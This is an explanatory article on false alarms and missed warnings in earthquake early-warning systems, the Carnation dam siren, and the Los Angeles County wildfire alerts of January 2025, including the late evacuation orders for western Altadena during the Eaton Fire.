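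Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon after a false alarm, including some outside the alerted area for comparison. Most remained willing to follow earthquake alerts, though they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. In *Public preferences and expectations from an earthquake early warning alert*, the same researchers report that people still preferred fast, uncertain alerts, as they had in surveys in 2022 and 2023. These are stated preferences after a single false alarm, so they are weak evidence of how people would act after repeated false alarms.

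### ShakeAlert's record and the earthquake that never happened

The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* counts 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes between October 2019 and September 2023. The system put seven of the 12 in the wrong place and underestimated the magnitude of the other five. If each alert was for a separate earthquake, the hit rate was 77%.

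Many of the misses were at the edge of the sensor network or offshore. Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* that ShakeAlert produced no estimate for four earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, all at the network's edge. It placed three others more than 100 kilometres from their true locations, so they counted as missed. More sensors could prevent some of these errors, but a lower threshold would not.

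The false alarm ratio depends on what people want the alerts for. All 41 alerts were for real earthquakes, so someone who wants to know about any earthquake would count no false alarms. But the shaking was light and did little damage, so someone who cares only about damage would count nearly every alert as false. These figures are of little use for predicting how the system would perform in a major earthquake.

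ShakeAlert performed poorly in an earlier large earthquake, the magnitude 7.1 that struck near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Performance during the 2019 Ridgecrest Earthquake Sequence* concludes that the shaking in Los Angeles County warranted public alerts, but the system underestimated the magnitude by 0.8 units, an error large enough to cut the predicted shaking by more than 40%. The researchers traced the error to software and hardware problems. Since March 2024 ShakeAlert has also used satellite positioning data, which should help it measure large earthquakes.

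On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that did not happen. Graff (2025) reports in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that phones buzzed hundreds of miles away. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that the system had sometimes alerted too many people, but this was its first "through and through" false alert.

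USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the preliminary cause. The software mistook signals from five seismometers for an earthquake:

- Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and ShakeAlert's data centres.
- A fourth had itself malfunctioned.
- The fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise.

Requiring several sensors to agree protects against false alerts only if the sensors fail independently, and one fault had affected three of them. Software that recognised when stations shared a communications link could treat their agreement as weaker evidence. That might prevent a similar false alert without slowing real ones, whereas waiting for more stations would reduce warning time. USGS is changing how the software recognises false signals and says it intends to keep alerts as fast as they are now.

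A higher threshold would have helped little in Nevada. A real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would have justified an alert nearby, so raising the threshold would only have reduced the number of people alerted.

### Two more seconds in Sichuan

Real earthquakes can also trigger greatly exaggerated alerts. On 24 August 2026, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Yibin, in China's Sichuan province. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the successive estimates of the Institute of Care-life, a Chengdu laboratory that runs a warning network.

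| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 3.9 |

The institute sent its alert based on the first estimate and later apologised for the panic. Waiting two seconds would have avoided the error. In a real disaster, that delay would have shortened everyone's warning by two seconds. S-waves travel 7 kilometres in that time, so people in a ring 7 kilometres wide would have had no warning at all.

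A plausibility check might have helped without delaying the alert. Minson and colleagues (2018) found that an ideal system could recognise a magnitude of at most about 6.9 after five seconds, assuming the earthquake grew fast. Software that capped its estimates at that limit would still have overestimated the Yibin earthquake, but it would have alerted a smaller area.

Japan's system made a similar error on 16 October 2026, when it forecast a magnitude 9.9 earthquake and withdrew the alert eight minutes later. AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) reports that the real earthquake was much weaker. The delay makes no difference to people who have already come out from under a table, but it is long enough for people on the coast to set off for high ground in fear of a tsunami.

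### Phones as seismometers

Google's system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. Stogaitis (2025) explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that when a stationary phone detects a possible P-wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server. The server compares signals from many phones to confirm the earthquake and estimate its magnitude. Phones where the system expects light shaking receive a quiet "BeAware" message. Phones where it expects stronger shaking receive a "TakeAction" alert, which fills the screen and makes a loud noise. Using two levels limits the harm from false alarms about weak shaking, because the quiet message does not startle anyone into running.

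By July 2025 the system had detected more than 18,000 earthquakes and issued alerts for over 2,000 of them. False detections seem to be rare. Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* reports that only three of the 1,279 alerts up to March 2024 were false. Thunderstorms caused two, and the third came from a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once.

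Late alerts are a bigger problem. In user feedback, 85% of people who experienced an earthquake said they received an alert, but only 36% received it before the shaking started, while 28% received it during the shaking and 23% afterwards. If late alerts count as misses, the hit rate is much closer to 36% than to 85%, although some people alerted during the shaking may still have had time to take cover before it was strongest.

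In April 2025, Android's alert system detected a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*). Overall, 99% of its alerts were correct. The median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds, but people who felt moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds, as the limits on timeliness would suggest.

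The most serious known miss by Google's earthquake alert system came in the Türkiye earthquake of February 2023. Google has acknowledged that the software estimated the first shock, of magnitude 7.8, at below magnitude 5, so almost nobody received the loud alert. The median error in the system's first magnitude estimates has since fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 units, according to Stogaitis. However, a median can hide rare, very large errors in the most important earthquakes.

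Users seem to mind false alarms very little. In Google's survey, 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still called it very helpful. However, the people most annoyed by an alert may be less likely to answer a survey, or may have switched the alerts off. Phone alerts also reach places that have no other warning. *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026) gives the example of Venezuela, which has no national system and had two deadly earthquakes in June 2026.

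## The Los Angeles fires of January 2025: an alert sent too widely and orders sent too late

Better detection helps only if the warning reaches the right people in time. Los Angeles County did not order western Altadena to evacuate until early on 8 January 2025, more than two hours after houses there had caught fire. The next afternoon, it sent almost everyone in the county an alert meant for people near another fire.

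In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) explained how an alert normally goes out. The county is divided into numbered evacuation zones. Commanders at a fire choose which zones to warn, and a representative of the Office of Emergency Management relays the list to the county's emergency operations centre. Staff there write the message and send it through software made by Genasys. A federal system then delivers it to phones in those zones. A mistake or delay at any step can make the warning wrong or late, even if the commanders understand the fire well.

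### An alert for ten million people

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January, staff sent an alert meant for the area around the Kenneth Fire, in the west of the county. Genasys's chief executive said staff had marked the area correctly on the map, according to Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says*. But the boundary never reached the federal system, and the alert went to the whole county.

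The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) attributes the overly wide alert to a software failure. Genasys believes that a network disruption stopped the alert's boundary from uploading, though it never reproduced the error. Its software did not tell staff that the boundary was missing. Nearly 10 million people received the alert. Staff cancelled it after 2 minutes and 47 seconds, and a correction followed 20 minutes later. The original alert was vague about the location, so people far from the fire could not easily tell that it wasn't meant for them.

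Phones kept receiving old alerts for days. In its letter, the county attributed this to mobile phone towers regaining power, but Garcia's report rejects that explanation and attributes the repeats to technical problems such as overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and alerts that stayed active for too long.

If each recipient lost five minutes, valued at the $11.50 an hour that Sutter and Erickson used for tornado warnings, the alert cost about $10 million, less than the value of one life. This estimate leaves out fear, accidents and any later loss of trust. Some people may also have switched off emergency alerts and would miss the next real one.

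When a boundary is missing, software that alerts everyone sends millions a false alarm, but withholding the alert leaves the people beside the fire without a warning. Asking the sender to confirm takes a few seconds and avoids both errors. Genasys has since added such a prompt.

### The siren at Carnation

Carnation, a town of just over 2,000 people in Washington State, lies downstream of a 200-foot dam that supplies water to Seattle. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could reach the town, and residents would have at most an hour to get out. The science magazine Nautilus reports that the warning siren gave eight false alarms in four years.

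The first false alarm, in July 2020, lasted more than 40 minutes. A recorded voice announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to leave. Traffic out of town stopped, and a horse trailer blocked another road. One resident, Collienne Becker, gave up trying to escape and went home expecting to die. A passing driver who had seen a Facebook post told her the alarm was false.

A crew working on the warning system had set off the alarm by accident. Nothing was wrong with the dam, so even a perfect sensor on it would not have prevented this. Nautilus does not give causes for the other seven alarms. The town declared a state of emergency after the sixth, in August 2023. Seattle installed a new system that October, but residents complained that it was too quiet, which would make a real warning easier to miss. After an upgrade, it gave another false alarm the following March.

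Becker now leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly test. She says if the siren sounded again, she would wait to find out whether it was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren went off, but nobody else came. However, the director of a centre for older people says the centre is better prepared than before. These are only a few accounts, and some residents may have stayed at home because they had already heard that an alarm was false. Still, the accounts suggest a stronger cry-wolf effect than most of the tornado surveys found.

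Ignoring the siren is probably a mistake even now. If the dam fails once in 10,000 years and the siren sounds falsely twice a year, about 1 alarm in 20,000 is real. If staying in town during a real failure meant a 50% chance of death, avoiding that risk would be worth about $355 per person per alarm at the Department of Transportation's value of a life, much more than a trip to higher ground costs. Checking first makes sense if it takes two minutes, but not if it takes 40, as it did in 2020.

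Hawaii had a similar false alarm in January 2018, when a state agency mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way. The correction came 38 minutes later. In a later survey that Nautilus describes, at least one person said they could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to protect themselves next time.

Misses can also change behavior. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, participants spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Those whose forecasts often raised false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not they had received a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of safety. Losing points is very different from losing a house, but people in Altadena may also have learned not to trust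 forecasts of safety.

### Nine hours in Altadena

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January in the mountains above Altadena, a town of about 43,000 people. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) reconstructs the night from phone records, dispatch logs and interviews. The National Weather Service had been warning of severe winds for a week. At 6:45 p.m. the wind grounded every aircraft, and the commanders lost their view of the fire.

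Three minutes later the county told people in 12 zones to stay alert, and at 7:26 p.m. it ordered the first evacuations. All the Altadena zones in these messages were east of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through the town. A 1993 fire in the same mountains had moved mainly east, and this one at first did the same. The commanders believed the zones up to Lake Avenue gave them a wide safety margin.

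People west of Lake Avenue received no official warning or order until 3:25 a.m. Eighteen of the 19 people who died in the Eaton Fire were in western Altadena, according to *West Altadena rescue came nearly 4 hours before Eaton fire evacuations ordered*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by the Miami Herald.

The table shows the evidence that the fire was threatening the west side, and what became of it.

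| Time | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:08–9:52 p.m. | Satellite images show the fire moving west through the mountains | The commanders did not have the images |
| From 10:22 p.m. | Several radio calls report fire spreading towards Lake Avenue | No alert for the west side |
| 11:38–11:49 p.m. | A deputy passes a west-side resident's request for evacuation to the command post, and a fire chief reports a burning building at the same junction | Rescuers help the resident, but neighbours get no alert |
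| 12:55 a.m. | A deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue, the first that damage records confirm | No alert for the west side |
| 2:18 a.m. | Firefighters report by radio that the fire is moving west along the foothills | Commanders start choosing zones to evacuate |
| 2:33 a.m. | A police officer reports a whole street on fire west of Lake Avenue | The orders are still in preparation |
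| 3:25 a.m. | | The county sends the orders |

The 10:22 p.m. entry comes from the Los Angeles Times' account of a timeline by the Fire Safety Research Institute, which the state governor commissioned to study the fires.

### What the commanders knew

Until about 10 p.m., the main problem was a lack of information. The fire was moving west on slopes that nobody on the ground could see.

From then on, the county had information but did not turn it into a warning. Since about 10:15 p.m., dispatchers had been forwarding emergency calls to the operations chief, who had to decide which ones the few available crews should answer. Between 1 and 2 a.m., firefighters and police were dealing with about 30 burning buildings, which meant a new request every two minutes. Someone sorting calls at that rate has little time to notice that they are coming from farther west. For about two hours after midnight,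 the commanders also worried about a possible catastrophe at NASA's nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Some early reports were also unreliable. According to Los Angeles County's synopsis of a review by the consultancy McChrystal Group, emergency callers reported fire west of Lake Avenue from 10:50 p.m., but none of the addresses appears in the later damage records. The Sheriff's Department says the woman rescuers helped before midnight was in no immediate danger from the fire, and that fallen power lines probably caused the blaze near her home.

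Whether anyone asked for a wider evacuation that night is also disputed. Fire staff in the field remembered suggesting shortly before midnight that the county evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada. Citygate found text messages, sent just after the phone call, that named only two zones on the eastern side. The amendment to the McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) accepts that the texts do not confirm the suggestion. They do not rule it out either, since the six-minute call could have covered more than the texts did.

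Citygate's timeline records several fires west of Lake Avenue before 3:25 a.m. Citygate still concludes that there was "no failure" to order the evacuation sooner, partly because the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until about 5:13 a.m. The front's position is the wrong measure of danger. Power lines may well have started the earliest of those fires, but in winds strong enough to ground aircraft, and with no spare fire engines, a burning house threatens the next street whatever started it. Citygate worked for the county's lawyers at the Fire Department's request, which is a reason to read its conclusion with some caution.

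The cost–loss rule supports an earlier order. At the $375 per person used earlier for hurricanes, evacuating all of Altadena would have cost about $16 million. Preventing 18 deaths is worth about $256 million. A 6% chance of the fire reaching the west side would have justified an order that saved all 18 people, and a 13% chance would have justified one that saved only half of them. The commanders could not know how many people would die, but by midnight the chance of the fire spreading west was probably at least 13%. A message telling people to get ready would have cost almost nothing.

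### Sixty-seven minutes to send a decision

The orders went out 67 minutes after the commanders heard that the fire was moving west. About 42 minutes passed before the list of zones reached the emergency operations centre, and staff there took another 25 minutes to send the alerts. More accurate information about the fire would not have shortened either step.

The Calaveras zone fared worse. The Los Angeles Times found that deputies there reported at 3 a.m. that fire had taken over the area, but residents did not receive an evacuation order until about 5:45 a.m., late enough to count as a miss for at least some of them.

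McChrystal Group's explanation, as summarised by Los Angeles County (2025), was that county policies contradicted one another about who had the authority to order an evacuation, agencies' computer systems did not connect, mobile coverage was unreliable, and the dispatch system was 38 years old. *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (McChrystal Group, 2025) adds that the emergency management office had 37 full-time staff for the whole county, and that law enforcement was short of more than 900 staff. The review found "no single point of failure", which seems fair, although it also makes it easy for everyone to avoid blame.

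Some people may not have received the alerts that were sent, because power cuts had shut down phone towers or coverage was poor where they lived. Others were reassured by a claim that spread on social media, "The fire is moving east". No official message contradicted it, so people on the west side had reason to think they were safe. The CalMatters opinion article *Did Altadena’s unincorporated status play a role in safety lapses* (2026) reports that most Altadena residents polled said nobody had warned them.

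Later state reviews were more critical than Citygate. In October 2026 the Fire Safety Research Institute's analysis affirmed that city and county agencies had failed to plan, communicate and respond adequately (MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026)). In December the state auditor found delayed evacuation alerts and gaps in emergency planning (MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026)).

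FireRescue1 reports that counties across California had already commissioned reviews after earlier fires, including the 2017 Tubbs Fire and the 2018 Camp Fire, and that these reviews found severe coordination problems and failures to send alerts.

### What better detection could add

FireGuard, a National Guard program, uses satellites to map a fire's heat every 15 to 45 minutes. If the commanders had received its images that night, they could have seen the fire moving west by about 10 p.m., more than five hours before the evacuation order.

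But the images would have been misleading later. At 3:53 a.m. they showed the fire front two blocks east of Lake Avenue, 80 minutes after the police officer had reported a whole street burning west of the avenue. FireGuard tracks the main front and does not detect spot fires or windblown embers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Commanders who relied on it alone might have waited even longer.

Cameras can help earlier, by detecting the first smoke. In California's ALERTCalifornia network, AI software searches camera images for smoke, and a person checks each possible fire before anyone sends a crew. That check matters because the cameras produce so many images. Suppose 1,000 cameras each take one picture a minute, and the software wrongly flags smoke in 1 of every 100,000 pictures. It will raise about 14 false alarms a day. If there are also 10 real fires that day and it catches 9, about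 60% of its alarms will be false, but one person spending a minute on each alarm could check them all in less than half an hour. If the software were wrong once in every 1,000 pictures, checking the false alarms would take 24 hours a day.

Each false alarm takes up only about a minute of a dispatcher's time, so engineers can set the software to flag even faint signs of smoke. A minute's delay is usually acceptable for a fire, though it would be far too long for an earthquake.

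Spotting a fire sooner helps firefighters reach it while it is small, but it leads to an earlier evacuation only if officials use the extra minutes to issue an order. A test that compares the software's detection time with the time of the first emergency call can't show whether they do. To find out, researchers would need to compare when officials issued orders and when residents left in similar fires with and without an early camera alarm.

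Detecting the fire earlier would probably have made little difference to western Altadena, which was not ordered to evacuate until more than nine hours after the fire began. The county sent its first message about half an hour after the start, and none of Citygate's 23 findings concerns a delay in noticing the fire.

### Changes since the fires

The county moved quickly to fix the fault behind the countywide alert. The state sent the county's phone alerts from 10 January 2025 until the county returned to Genasys on 30 January. The software now has the new prompt, and the county's message templates include the date and time. Federal rules give mobile phone companies until December 2026 to add maps to alerts that show people where they are in relation to the emergency. With such a map, someone 40 miles from the Kenneth Fire could have seen at once that the alert was not for them.

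The Los Angeles County Fire Department has mostly worked on getting better information. It now uses FireGuard, has begun buying a new dispatch system and is testing satellite imagery from the company OroraTech, according to its *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026). The department says this imagery can track embers, which would address FireGuard's main weakness, but gives no figures for the imagery's accuracy.

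It also supports Citygate's proposal to assign one person at dangerous fires solely to gather information and advise the commanders. On the night of the Eaton Fire, that person could have plotted the emergency calls on a map and perhaps noticed the westward pattern before 2:18 a.m.

McChrystal recommended clearer rules on who can order an evacuation and more staff for the emergency management office, changes that address the delays satellites cannot. The state auditor's findings and recommendations in December 2026 were similar to those in earlier reports, according to *State audit of response to Eaton and Palisades fires echoes earlier reports* (Stone, 2026).

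Automatically warning the zones next to those under an evacuation order might have helped, and would have required no new equipment. The county had no such policy in January 2025. At 9 p.m. on the night of the fire, it ordered people to leave two zones just east of Lake Avenue. Under such a policy, their neighbours across the street would have received a warning more than six hours before their own evacuation order came.
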